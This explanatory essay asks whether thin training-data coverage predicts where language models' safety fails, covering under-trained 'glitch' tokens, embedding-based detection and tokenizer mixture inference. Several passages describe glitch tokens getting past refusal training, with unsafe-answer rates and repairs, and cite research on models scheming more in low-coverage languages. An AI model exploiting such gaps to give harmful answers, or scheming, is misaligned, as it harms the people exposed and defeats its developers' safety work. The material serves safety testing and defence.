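# Predicting where a language model's safety is weakest from gaps in its training data

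## Training coverage and the claim that it predicts safety

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on an enormous body of existing text, adjusting it when its predictions are wrong. That text is very uneven, with a great deal of English but little Hausa, and thousands of pages about famous politicians but perhaps one about a village schoolteacher. Training coverage is the amount of training text that is in a given language, is about a given topic or fact, or contains a given word.

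Some researchers suspect that training coverage can predict where a model will misbehave. In *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that a model will scheme more, meaning pursue a hidden aim while pretending to cooperate, in languages that made up a small share of its training text. Low coverage might also predict made-up facts, overconfident answers and failures to refuse dangerous requests. If so, a developer could find the gaps in the training data and test the model in those areas first.

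### Tokens and embeddings

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of one. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes the usual method, byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces into longer ones by a fixed set of rules. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries in Meta's Llama 2 and 256,000 in Google's Gemma.

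Developers derive the tokenizer's merging rules from a sample of text that is smaller than the model's training data and sometimes quite different from it. So a string can be added to the vocabulary but rarely appear in training. Researchers call such a string an under-trained token, and it is about the smallest gap in coverage that a model can have.

The model stores an embedding for each token, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that represents the token in all later calculations. Training gradually adjusts these numbers so that tokens with similar uses end up with similar lists. If a token rarely appears in the training data, there are few chances to make its embedding useful.

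### Pretraining and safety training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up grammar, arithmetic, programming, many facts and some command of many languages, but it does not reliably learn to refuse requests for help with a crime.

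Developers teach that afterwards, in post-training, which covers everything after pretraining. Safety training is the part that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe the process in unusual detail for a family of models that Swiss research institutions released together with the training data. They first trained the models on about four million examples of instructions with good answers. Then they took some 450,000 further prompts, collected candidate answers to each, scored the answers automatically, and trained the models towards those with high scores. A written charter of principles guided the scoring of controversial questions. They intended this second stage to shape honesty, safety and refusal, among other things.

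Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, another open model, went through 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, a ratio of about 130 to 1. It gives 8 trillion and 37.5 billion for a second model, or more than 200 to 1. Safety training's share is smaller still, since post-training also has to cover mathematics, code and ordinary conversation. Among the four million Apertus examples, the one component with "safety" in its label makes up about 1%.

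Refusal, one of several behaviours that safety training aims for, means declining to answer, ideally only when the request is harmful. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) sorts a model's responses to harmful requests into refusals, answers that address the request, and unclear cases, in which the model misunderstood or went off topic. The unclear category matters because a model with a poor grasp of a language may fail to refuse and still give no help.

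An honest person says what they believe and admits what they don't know. Researchers also apply the word "honest" to models, though people disagree about what a model's beliefs would be. In practice, researchers mostly check whether a model presents false statements as fact and whether it says "I don't know" when it has no good basis for an answer. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

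### Two kinds of coverage

Training has two stages, so there are two kinds of coverage, which people often confuse. Pretraining coverage is how much text of a given kind was in the data the model first learned to predict. Safety-training coverage is how much of the later, smaller set of safety examples was of that kind. A language can have plenty of pretraining coverage but no safety-training coverage.

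Apertus shows how much a model's language coverage can differ between pretraining, safety training and safety testing. Its pretraining text came from 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. Its post-training data covered 149 languages, but that figure overstates how many safety training covered, because a language can be included in post-training for other reasons. Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak in Switzerland, has some 46,000 examples in the post-training data, including dictionary entries, translated sentences and exercises in telling the regional varieties apart. Such examples should improve a model's Romansh, but they don't teach it to refuse a request in Romansh for help with a crime. The multilingual safety benchmark that Hernández-Cano and colleagues used covered 12 languages, and they acknowledge that they did not test every language in the training data.

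Counting languages can mislead in another way. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, and argue that multilingual datasets should be judged one language at a time. A dataset with 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain only a few hundred prompts in a particular language, machine-translated from English and checked by one person. Open multilingual safety data is scarce to begin with, as *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) also points out.

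Researchers don't all classify "low-resource languages", those with little text available for training, in the same way. A common convention applies the term to languages that make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Swahili is low-resource by that rule, but Onuoha and colleagues place it in a middle tier because it has more curated datasets than Hausa. Of these two measures, only the share of web text is a direct guess at pretraining coverage.

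Machine-learning researchers have long called an input out-of-distribution when it differs in kind from the training data. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists examples for language models, such as a change of language, highly specialised jargon, or a medical abbreviation that was not in the training data.

This vocabulary is hard to apply to a model trained on much of the web, because its training data includes a little of almost everything. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between inside and outside as blurred for this reason. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by starting with a toy model trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories, which should contain no spelling mistakes. The test sentences had spelling mistakes added, which were almost certainly new to the model. Nobody can be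 that sure about what is new to a commercial model, which is a reason to treat coverage as a matter of degree, from thin to thick.

Whether an input is covered also depends on which training data is meant. Wei and colleagues point out that an input can lie well within the pretraining text but outside the safety training. They use the term mismatched generalization for the resulting failure, in which the model's abilities extend further than its safety training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, similarly cautions that broad pretraining increases coverage, but the prompt style, task or safety policy can still change afterward.

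### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the claim that coverage predicts safety runs like this:

Premise 1: Thin training coverage leaves traces that people can measure without seeing the training data.

Premise 2: Models perform worse where coverage was thin.

Premise 3: Safety behaviour weakens in the same places, and by more than ability does.

Premise 4: The link is tight enough to rank areas that nobody has tested.

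Conclusion: Traces of thin coverage can direct safety testing.

The comparison with ability in Premise 3 matters a great deal for refusals. Suppose a model gets worse at Igbo because it was trained on too little Igbo text, and gets worse at refusing in Igbo to the same degree. Then by the time it stops refusing harmful requests in Igbo, it can no longer answer them usefully, so a person who wants help with a crime gains little by asking in Igbo. The dangerous case is a language in which the model can still explain how to do something harmful but no longer reliably refuses to.

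The comparison comes out differently for honesty, because low ability is itself part of the hazard. A model with few facts about a subject has more opportunities to invent them, and its ignorance does harm mainly when it keeps a confident tone instead of admitting the gap. Evidence that refusals weaken in languages with little training data would therefore not show that calibration weakens there too, and someone may reasonably accept Premise 3 for one behaviour and reject it for the other.

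There is also an unstated step between Premise 2 and Premise 3. Poor performance in a language seems to be a matter of pretraining coverage, which doesn't by itself explain why safety would be weak there too. One possible explanation is that safety data is scarce wherever web text is scarce. Another is that refusals learned in English carry over to other languages, but do so poorly where pretraining gave the model a weak grasp of the language. These explanations lead to different predictions for a language with abundant web text and no safety data. If the first is right, refusals in that language should be unreliable, and a search for gaps in pretraining data would miss the problem. If the second is right, refusals should hold up fairly well.

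*LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for four West African languages, shows how easily this step is missed. It ranks the languages by their digital footprint, with Yoruba first, Igbo and Hausa next, and Igala, which has almost none, last. It then proposes that refusals should grow stronger with a language's share of the safety-training data, and treats the footprint as a guide to that share. The footprint measures how much text a language has on Wikipedia and in research datasets. That is a different quantity from how much text in the language a company used to teach refusals, though the two may be related. *LSR* also uses the ranking to explain results it already had, whereas Premise 4 requires a ranking made before the tests.

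### Why developers want a shortcut

Nobody can test a language model on every possible prompt. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about 10^51 different ten-token prompts. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to check individually, so testers have to choose which kinds of prompts to sample.

The problem is easy to see with languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a joint exercise that tested two models in 10 languages on five categories, such as privacy and violent crime, for a total of 50 combinations of language and category per model. A third model judged the answers, and human annotators then checked its judgments. Testing the same five categories in all 1,811 languages of the Apertus pretraining data would require 9,055 combinations per model. *Evaluation Awareness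 Beyond English* (2026) notes a persistent gap between the languages that safety research covers and those that companies serve.

Developers do not publish how much text of each kind went into a model, so testers usually cannot look up where there was least and test there. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. One indicator is whether a company discloses the mix of languages in its training text.

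*What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the documentation of 41 releases of openly downloadable models from 17 model families, applying a subset of the same indicators to pretraining alone. Two releases met the standard for languages and three met the standard for subject matter. Later releases did not always improve on earlier ones. Llama 2 received credit for its account of languages, but Llama 3.1 did not. The lack of a published breakdown matters less for 14 of the releases, because their developers provided substantial access to the training data or the means of reconstructing it, so researchers could do much of the counting themselves. For the other 27, researchers can examine only the finished model.

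Premise 1 matters here. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) observes that the most capable models are available only through their owners' interfaces, and that even the strongest downloadable ones typically come without their training data. Researchers can inspect a downloadable model's embeddings for signs of thin training, but for a closed model they have little except its answers and what they can infer from public text. Truong and colleagues did not have the language shares for Qwen3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so they estimated from reports on related models that English and Chinese dominated its training data. They put those two languages in one group and Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Vietnamese in another, and did not try to order the languages within either group.

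Suppose a developer is about to release a model in a hundred languages but can test only five of them properly. If refusals are badly unreliable in ten unidentified languages, five languages drawn at random will include at least one of the ten about 42% of the time. If coverage is a rough guide, so that all ten are among the fifty languages with the least training text, drawing the five from those fifty raises the chance to about 69%. If all ten are among the twenty with the least text, drawing from those twenty raises it to 98%, and the developer will find two or three of the ten on average.

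A general finding that low-resource languages do worse may therefore be true but not much help, since most of the hundred languages could be low-resource. The developer needs a ranking within that group, which Premise 4 is supposed to provide. The ranking has to reflect danger as well as scarcity of text. In the five languages with the least text, the model might barely be able to form a sentence. The more dangerous languages could be those with enough text for fluent answers but too little safety training for dependable refusals, and a developer who tested only the five with the least text would miss them.

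## Under-trained tokens and how embeddings reveal them

Premise 1, that thin coverage leaves measurable traces, is easiest to check on single tokens. When a model's training data is public, researchers can count how often each token occurs in it and then examine that token's embedding. There is much less evidence on whether under-trained tokens also make a model behave unsafely.

### Why a vocabulary contains tokens the model hardly saw

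One reason is the mismatch between the tokenizer's sample of text and the model's training data. GPT-2's vocabulary, which OpenAI reused for GPT-3, contains " SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of someone who posted very often in a Reddit forum where people count upwards together. The usual explanation is that the tokenizer's sample included those counting threads and the training data left them out. (The merging rules also reflect how much of each language was in the sample, which is a clue to coverage of a different kind.)

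Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, because it keeps the shorter tokens that it merges into a longer one, even if the longer token replaces nearly all their occurrences. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Alibaba's Qwen3.8, whose tokenizer forms the token "Infrastructure" using the fragment "rastructure". The model receives the whole word as one token, so it rarely receives the token for "rastructure", which appears only when those letters are not part of a longer token.

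Some vocabulary entries are left unused by design. Developers reserve placeholder tokens for later use, and many vocabularies include all 256 possible bytes (the units in which computers store text), although a few of those bytes never occur in valid text. Researchers can use these tokens as a reference group because they know, without access to the training data, that the tokens never appeared in it.

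### SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins first noticed the problem by accident, while grouping tokens by the similarity of their embeddings. Some odd strings kept turning up near the middle of the groups. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) reports that these tokens made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave very strangely, and *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) explains that they were the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

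Many of the tokens made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt, even at a setting where the answer should never vary. Some of the answers were insults. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) records that one version of GPT-3 replied "Distribute" when asked to repeat the name SolidGoldMagikarp. By mid-February 2023, OpenAI seemed to have patched ChatGPT, but the older models still had the problem.

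People call under-trained tokens "glitch tokens", but that term describes a model's behaviour rather than its cause. The two groups overlap only in part, because a model can also mishandle a token that appeared millions of times in its training data.

### Land and Bartolo's method

In 2024, Land and Bartolo supplied a general method for finding such tokens in other models, which the 2023 discovery had lacked. They compute a number for each token from the model's parameters, then prompt the model with each of the 2% of tokens that look most suspicious to see whether it can handle them. Which number they compute depends on how the model stores its embeddings.

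Many models keep two embeddings for every token. The model uses the input embedding when the token appears in the text it is reading, and the output embedding when it scores the token as a possible next token. The score is the dot product u·h, where u is the token's output embedding and h is a list of numbers representing the text so far. The model converts all the scores into probabilities. In the simplest form of training, each step then changes u by

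−η(p − y)h

where η is the learning rate (the size of the steps), p is the probability that the model gave the token, and y is 1 if the token really did come next and 0 if it didn't.

For a token that never occurs, y is always 0. Every step therefore pushes its output embedding slightly away from h, and no step ever pushes it back. All the absent tokens receive nearly the same pushes, so their output embeddings end up pointing in nearly the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of tokens that are known to be unused, such as the placeholders. If m is this average, the cosine distance of any other token from it is

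1 − (u·m) / (|u||m|)

which is 0 when u and m point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A token with a very small distance looks, to judge by its output embedding, like a token that the model never saw.

Input embeddings need a different measurement. The training text affects a token's input embedding only when the token appears in it. If the token never appears, its embedding changes only through weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks every parameter by a tiny proportion at every step to keep the numbers from growing too large. Land and Bartolo therefore measure the norm of the input embedding, which is its length as a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). With learning rate η and decay setting λ, each step multiplies the norm of an unused token's embedding by 1 − ηλ.

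Suppose the learning rate η is 0.0003 and the weight decay λ is 0.1. Each step then multiplies the norm of an unused token's embedding by 0.99997. The embedding keeps 74% of its starting norm after 10,000 steps, 22% after 50,000, and about 5% after 100,000. Tokens that appear in the training data also receive gradient updates that offset this shrinkage. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which weakens the effect. If the rate falls steadily to a tenth of its starting value over the 100,000 steps, the unused token keeps about 19% of its norm, which is still low enough to stand out.

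The norm is a poor guide for models such as GPT-2 that use the same embedding for input and output. In these models, updates from the output side keep changing the embedding of a token that is absent from the training data, so it doesn't simply shrink toward zero. The cosine distance still works because it relies on those updates.

Neither number proves that a token causes trouble, so the method ends by testing the model with prompts. Land and Bartolo use three differently worded prompts to ask the model to repeat the token, and count the token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% every time. Repetition is a good test because the model doesn't need to know what the string means. A model that can copy almost any string, including nonsense, should fail only when it can't recognise or produce the token.

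### Checking the method against real counts

The training data for OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is public, so Land and Bartolo could check their indicators of under-training against how often each token occurred in the data. The indicators followed the counts across ten orders of magnitude, from tokens that were practically absent to those that occurred billions of times.

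They also checked how many bad tokens the shortcut misses. They confirmed 175 of the 993 most suspicious tokens with prompts, then ran the same prompts on all 49,575 tokens and found 191. Testing 2% of the tokens therefore found about 92% of the failures. Roughly one in six of the suspicious tokens failed, compared with one in 3,000 of the rest.

This matches Premise 4 very closely, since the ranking was made before the tests and saved a lot of effort. However, it predicted failures to repeat a word, not safety failures. The task was also easier because a token either occurs in a stretch of text or doesn't, and because it has a single embedding to measure, which a language or subject lacks.

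### A model where low norms are not enough

OpenAI's gpt-oss, a pair of downloadable models from August 2025, is a harder case because OpenAI has not published the training data, but anyone can inspect the embeddings. GPT-4o and GPT-5 use the same vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so an odd token in gpt-oss is worth trying on those closed models too.

About 936 of the tokens have very low norms, around 2, while the highest norms among English tokens are over 200. Nearly all of the 936 are reserved placeholders, and most of the rest are single bytes that never occur in valid text. This agrees with the weight-decay argument but doesn't help a tester much, because a tester could have listed almost all of these tokens without looking at the embeddings.

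The tokens that cause trouble have high norms. The vocabulary contains many Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites, presumably because the tokenizer's sample contained a lot of spam. Several of these phrases have norms of 200 or more, not far below those of " code" (244) and "The" (233), so a search for low norms would miss them. A search near the average of all embeddings, where SolidGoldMagikarp was found, would also miss them because they lie far from it.

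Yet the models often can't read them. In a test of about fifty of the highest-norm Chinese tokens, the larger gpt-oss model had four attempts to translate each one and name its language. It failed every attempt for about half of them. Claude 4, which has a different vocabulary, always answered correctly, so the phrases aren't obscure. GPT-5 has similar trouble with some Abkhaz tokens. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word for "people". The meanings are close enough to suggest that GPT-5 had learned something about the token.

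It is unclear why rare tokens would have long embeddings. Spam is repetitive, so the few occurrences of a phrase may have nearly identical surroundings, and each may push the embedding in the same direction. Another possibility is that some of the phrases weren't rare. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports that clusters of objectionable vocabulary are among the strongest patterns in the output embeddings of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The paper interprets this as a sign that such words were over-represented in training, the opposite of what produces glitch tokens. The spam phrases that gpt-oss translates reliably could also have been over-represented, but this seems unlikely for the ones it never gets right.

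What an embedding's norm indicates also depends on how the model was trained. Some developers apply weight decay to embeddings and others don't, and an embedding can have a low norm because it started out small. Land and Bartolo could compare OLMo's indicators with real token counts, and the indicators ranked tokens well at every level of frequency. In gpt-oss, low norms separate tokens that never appeared in training from all the others, but don't separate rare tokens from common ones. Someone testing a model with secret training data can't tell from the norms alone which of these cases applies, and has to prompt the model as well.

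### Why the newest counts are so much higher

Land and Bartolo typically found that between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary was under-trained. In *GlitchPatch*, from October 2026, Tang and colleagues found that glitch tokens made up 17.17% of the vocabulary in Llama 3.1 8B, 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B, and 14.88% on average over ten models. The two teams were counting different things, so the higher figures don't show that vocabularies have deteriorated.

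The later count uses the tests from GlitchQuiz, a framework that several of the same researchers introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026). A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails any one of three tests: repeating the token's text, spelling it out and counting its characters. Spelling and counting are difficult for any language model because it receives a token as a single unit and must have learned from other text which letters the token contains. About a quarter of Llama's 22,026 glitch tokens and a fifth of Qwen's 29,451 failed only the counting test.

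Dropping those two tests still leaves a large gap. On repetition alone, 9.1% of Llama's vocabulary and 6.8% of Qwen's fail. The main reason is probably that *GlitchPatch* has a stricter pass mark. The model gives one answer, which must match the token's text byte for byte. If a model gives the right token a probability of 30% and another token 40%, it will write the wrong one and the token fails. The same token easily passes Land and Bartolo's test, where a token fails only if its probability is below 1% on every prompt. Land and Bartolo also normally test only the most suspicious 2% of tokens, but this matters much less. When they tested OLMo's whole vocabulary, the share of failures rose only from 0.35% to 0.39%.

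The broader test measures ability as well as coverage. The Llama 3.1 models share a vocabulary and learned from essentially the same data, so each token had the same coverage in every model. Even so, the 70-billion-parameter model has 28% fewer glitch tokens than the 8-billion-parameter one. On repetition alone the difference is only 14%, which suggests that spelling and counting depend more on model size than repetition does.

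Li and colleagues had found the same problem in 2024. They ran similar tests on seven models and identified 7,895 glitch tokens. The two sizes of Llama 2 in their study have the same vocabulary, but only about a third of their glitch tokens were the same. Glitch tokens also made up more than 2% of the text, on average, in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. Truly rare tokens could hardly be so common. The glitch tokens included ordinary words and word parts, such as "wurden", a form of a very common German verb, which one Llama 2 model repeated as "werden".

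A high count on these tests is therefore weak evidence of thin training data. It may still matter to users, who care whether a model can read a word and not why it can't. But Land and Bartolo's strict test is better for inferring coverage, and it is a mistake to quote 17% as the share of under-trained tokens in Llama 3.1.

### Repairing a token by respelling it

The repair in *GlitchPatch* shows that a glitch token can be a gap in what a model learned about one token, rather than about the text that token represents. The same text can usually be split into tokens in more than one way, so a model that can't read "rastructure" as a single token may be able to read it as several shorter, more familiar ones.

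Deleting the merging rule for each glitch token can create more glitch tokens than it repairs, as Tang and colleagues found in both models they tried. The deletions repaired 37% of Llama's glitch tokens and 41% of Qwen's, but Llama then failed on about 10% of its previously normal tokens and Qwen on about 6%. For example, the tokenizer needs the rule for "rastructure" to build "Infrastructure", so deleting that rule broke a word the model had handled well.

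GlitchPatch replaces glitch tokens in the input without changing the rules or the model. For each glitch token, it lists ways of writing the same text with normal tokens, ranks them with a score that takes little compute, and tests up to eight of the highest-ranked in full prompts. If the best performer also passes on a separate set of prompts, GlitchPatch adds it to a table. A small program then checks each request for glitch tokens and swaps in the replacements before the model receives the text. Requests without glitch tokens stay the same.

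This repaired 85% of the glitch tokens on average, and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. In one example, a model asked about "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, described a game about building forts. When it received the name as ordinary tokens, it described the library. Tang and colleagues also tested five models on 2,000 glitch tokens each, with tasks such as answering a question about a named thing or copying a sentence. Accuracy on these tasks rose from 45% to 68%.

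So the model had often learned about the subject but failed to recognise one way of writing its name. Respelling doesn't help when the training data thinly covers a whole language, because it can't supply vocabulary and grammar that the model never learned. Under-trained tokens are good evidence that gaps in training data leave traces in a model's parameters, but they may be a poor guide to the effects of larger gaps.

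Glitch tokens are also less common in everyday use than their share of the vocabulary suggests. Only 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks contained one. Across ten models, the repair applied to a total of 489 of those questions and changed whether the answer was right in only seven cases. A vocabulary, unlike the set of possible prompts, is also small enough to test completely. In 2024 Li and colleagues wrote that testing a whole vocabulary typically took over a week, which was one reason to look for shortcuts. Tang and colleagues have since tested every token in ten models. Developers can now often test tokens directly instead of relying on the prediction that Premise 4 offers.

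### What is known about safety

Most of the evidence on glitch tokens concerns garbled output, and much less concerns refusals. Li and colleagues sorted the failures of seven models by type. In the repetition test, the most common failure in every model was a string of random characters, which made up 72% of GPT-4's failures. In the spelling test, it was either random characters or misspellings. Only GPT-4 responded that it couldn't do the task, which accounted for 1% of its failures in repetition and 3% in spelling. In one of these cases, it refused to repeat an insulting word, which looks more like a result of safety training than a failure of it.

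Li and colleagues warn that glitch tokens can provoke toxic output, but they do not report how often this happens. Their only example is an older OpenAI model that responded to a string of punctuation with a crude insult. Their tests could not have measured refusals, because they included no harmful requests and the prompts were worded to keep safety training from interfering.

In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues report that glitch tokens can get past safety training in many models, including commercial ones, and that a token that works on one model often works on models with other tokenizers. They informed nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They also propose a repair called GlitchEdit, which replaces a glitch token's embedding with a blend of that embedding and those of nearby normal tokens. In their tests, this reduced the average rate of unsafe output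 from 96.36% to 2.87%.

The 96% rate probably doesn't apply to a typical glitch token. For *GlitchPatch*, largely the same team drew glitch tokens at random and put one into each of 1,000 harmful requests, for each of three models. They used GPT-5.6-Terra to classify the answers, and its labels matched those of two human annotators on 93% of a sample of 100. Without any repair, 23.4% of the answers were unsafe on average. The gap suggests that the 96% figure comes from tokens or prompts selected for their effect.

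| Model | Unsafe answers, no repair | After GlitchEdit | After GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3% | 6.2% | 4.1% |

Tang and colleagues don't report how often the models gave unsafe answers to the same requests without glitch tokens, but their repair allows a similar comparison. GlitchPatch changes how the text is split into tokens without changing the words. It lowered the average rate of unsafe answers by 17 percentage points, to 6.1%, and that drop must come almost entirely from removing the glitch tokens. The true effect may be a little larger, since roughly one glitch token in seven had no working replacement. If requests containing those tokens stayed as unsafe as before, the rate for the rest would be about 3%.

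This is evidence that refusals can fail because of how a model processes a single token. The rest of each request was in ordinary language, so the model presumably kept most of its ability to answer. Premise 3 describes this dangerous combination of failed refusal and retained ability. However, the judge assessed only whether the answers were unsafe, not whether they were accurate or useful to a criminal.

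Unsafe answers are linked less strongly to training coverage than to the tokens themselves. Tang and colleagues drew from all the tokens that failed any of the three tests, and most of those would pass Land and Bartolo's stricter test. Some were probably common tokens that the model just can't spell. The repairs also cast doubt on whether reading a token correctly and refusing safely go together. GlitchCleaner, a rival method that adds a small trained component to the model, repaired 71% of glitch tokens across the ten models, while GlitchEdit repaired 58%. But GlitchEdit reduced unsafe answers to 8.8% on average, compared with 15.6% for GlitchCleaner. Tang and colleagues point out that GlitchEdit targets unsafe behaviour directly, so a method can apparently improve refusals without restoring the model's ability to read the token as fully.

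OLMo would allow a cleaner test, because its token counts are public. Researchers could sort its tokens by how often they occurred in training and add tokens from each frequency level to the same harmful requests, along with a control set that has no added token. If refusals failed more often as the counts fell, and the model could still answer ordinary questions containing the same tokens, Premise 3 would hold for single tokens. If refusals failed just as often for common tokens that the model can't spell, the failures would come from how the model handles those tokens and would have little to do with the amount of training text.

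## Estimating how much of each language and topic a model saw

To find out how much of a language or subject a model saw, researchers need either its training data or indirect evidence. They can measure a token's embedding, but there is no equivalent measurement for a language like Swahili or a subject like chemistry.

### Counting in public training data

If the training data is public, anyone can run a language-identification program over it. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) describes using one to label each word separately in a training set of 167 billion tokens. English made up 82.35%, French 2.46% and Chinese 0.12%.

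Even a direct count can mislead for small languages. In this count, Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has nearly three times the share of Chinese, and Esperanto is slightly ahead of Japanese. Some of that may be real, but a program that classifies one word at a time has to guess the language of names and abbreviations. If it mistook one English word in a thousand for Esperanto, that error would account for 0.08 percentage points of Esperanto's 0.19% share.

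Topics are harder to count than languages because they have no fixed vocabulary. Researchers usually search for particular terms, as *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) does in the public training sets of OLMo and the older GPT-J. A search for a woman's name misses sentences where she appears only as "she", and it also counts sentences about other people with the same name.

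### What the order of merges reveals

Many developers publish the tokenizer even for closed models, so that customers can estimate what a request will cost. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) showed that a tokenizer's list of merge rules preserves a surprisingly exact record of the text used to train the tokenizer.

At each step, byte-pair encoding counts the pairs of neighbouring pieces in the sample text and merges the most frequent pair. The merged pair was therefore at least as frequent as every other pair at that step.

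Suppose a sample contained only English and French, and "th" merged before "de". Out of every 1,000 pairs, "th" occurs 30 times in English and 2 times in French, while "de" occurs 5 times in English and 25 times in French. If e is the English share of the sample, then

30e + 2(1 − e) ≥ 5e + 25(1 − e)

This simplifies to 48e ≥ 23, so English made up at least 48% of the sample.

Another merge can give an upper limit. Suppose the tokenizer merged "de" next, ahead of "in", which occurs 20 times per 1,000 pairs in English and 10 times in French. Then 5e + 25(1 − e) ≥ 20e + 10(1 − e), so e is at most 50%. Together, the two merges put the English share between 48% and 50%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each gives a similar inequality for every other pair available at that step.

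Finding the shares that best fit all these inequalities is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. Hayase and colleagues don't have the original sample, so they count pairs in other text from each language. These counts differ a little from the true ones, which can make the inequalities contradict each other. The program therefore allows violations and finds the shares that minimize the total violation. This can take up to a day for a commercial tokenizer.

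They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. For mixtures of 112 languages, the typical error in a language's share was about 0.014 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for random guesses. The method was less accurate for mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, with a typical error of 1.3 points. These kinds of text share most of their vocabulary, so their pair counts are similar.

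Accuracy also fell when the comparison text was a different kind of text from the tokenizer's sample. For tokenizers trained on web pages in ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7 when the pair counts came from Wikipedia instead of web pages. This mismatch is closer to what outsiders face with a commercial tokenizer, since they don't know which pages the company used.

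Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to commercial tokenizers. The remainder in each row is English.

| Tokenizer | Code | Languages other than English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3 (added merges only) | 30.2% | 48.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 18.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma | 25.9% | 28.4% |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5% | 3.7% |

The broad differences are believable. The sample used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer had about twelve times the non-English share of the sample used for GPT-3.5's, which fits OpenAI's presentation of GPT-4o as more multilingual than its predecessors.

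The small shares are much less believable. The estimate for Lojban, an invented language with very few speakers, is 0.2% of GPT-4o's sample. That is the same as the estimate for Slovak and twice the estimate for Marathi, which has tens of millions of native speakers. The web archive that supplied the comparison text contained about 3,000 times as much Marathi as Lojban, so the Lojban figure is almost certainly an error. The estimate for Swahili is 0.0% for every tokenizer. Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo are not among the 112 languages, which had to have at least one megabyte of text in the archive. The method can show that one company's sample was more multilingual than another's, but it can't rank the languages with the least text, which Premise 4 requires.

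### Tokenizers that don't match their models

These estimates describe the text the tokenizer was trained on, not the text the model was trained on. Developers often reuse an old tokenizer. OpenAI kept GPT-3.5's for GPT-4, and Meta kept the first Llama's for Llama 2. OLMo uses a tokenizer that another group built for GPT-NeoX, so the tokenizer's merges reflect text that OLMo's developers didn't choose.

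The mismatch is clearest for gpt-oss, which uses an extended version of GPT-4o's tokenizer. GPT-4o's tokenizer was trained on an estimated 39% non-English text, yet OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the model's training data as "mostly English". A tester who relied on the tokenizer's merges would greatly overestimate how much non-English text the model saw.

Developers may also deliberately train the tokenizer on a different mix of text than the model. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the first Llama's training data, but Hayase and colleagues estimate that books made up 23.1% of the data used to train its tokenizer. They suspect that Meta favoured books because books use more standard vocabulary than web pages.

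### Chinese spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

The order of merges also shows roughly how common a single phrase was. Tokenizers number tokens in the order they create them, so a higher number generally means a rarer string. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this to estimate how much spam was in GPT-4o's Chinese training text.

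A panel of six experts first sorted the more than 1,600 Chinese tokens longer than two characters and labelled 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted. Of these, 459 related to gambling and 219 to adult content. Most of the rest related to video sites or unofficial game servers, or were phrases with no clear use. The polluted share was 1.0% for Alibaba's Qwen models and zero for GPT-4, which has an older vocabulary.

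To convert a token's number into a frequency, Zhang and colleagues trained tokenizers on public datasets and counted how often each token occurred. They then fitted a curve of the form

F = a × i^b

where F is the token's frequency, i is its number, and b is negative because later tokens are rarer. They fitted upper and lower curves as well, to give a range.

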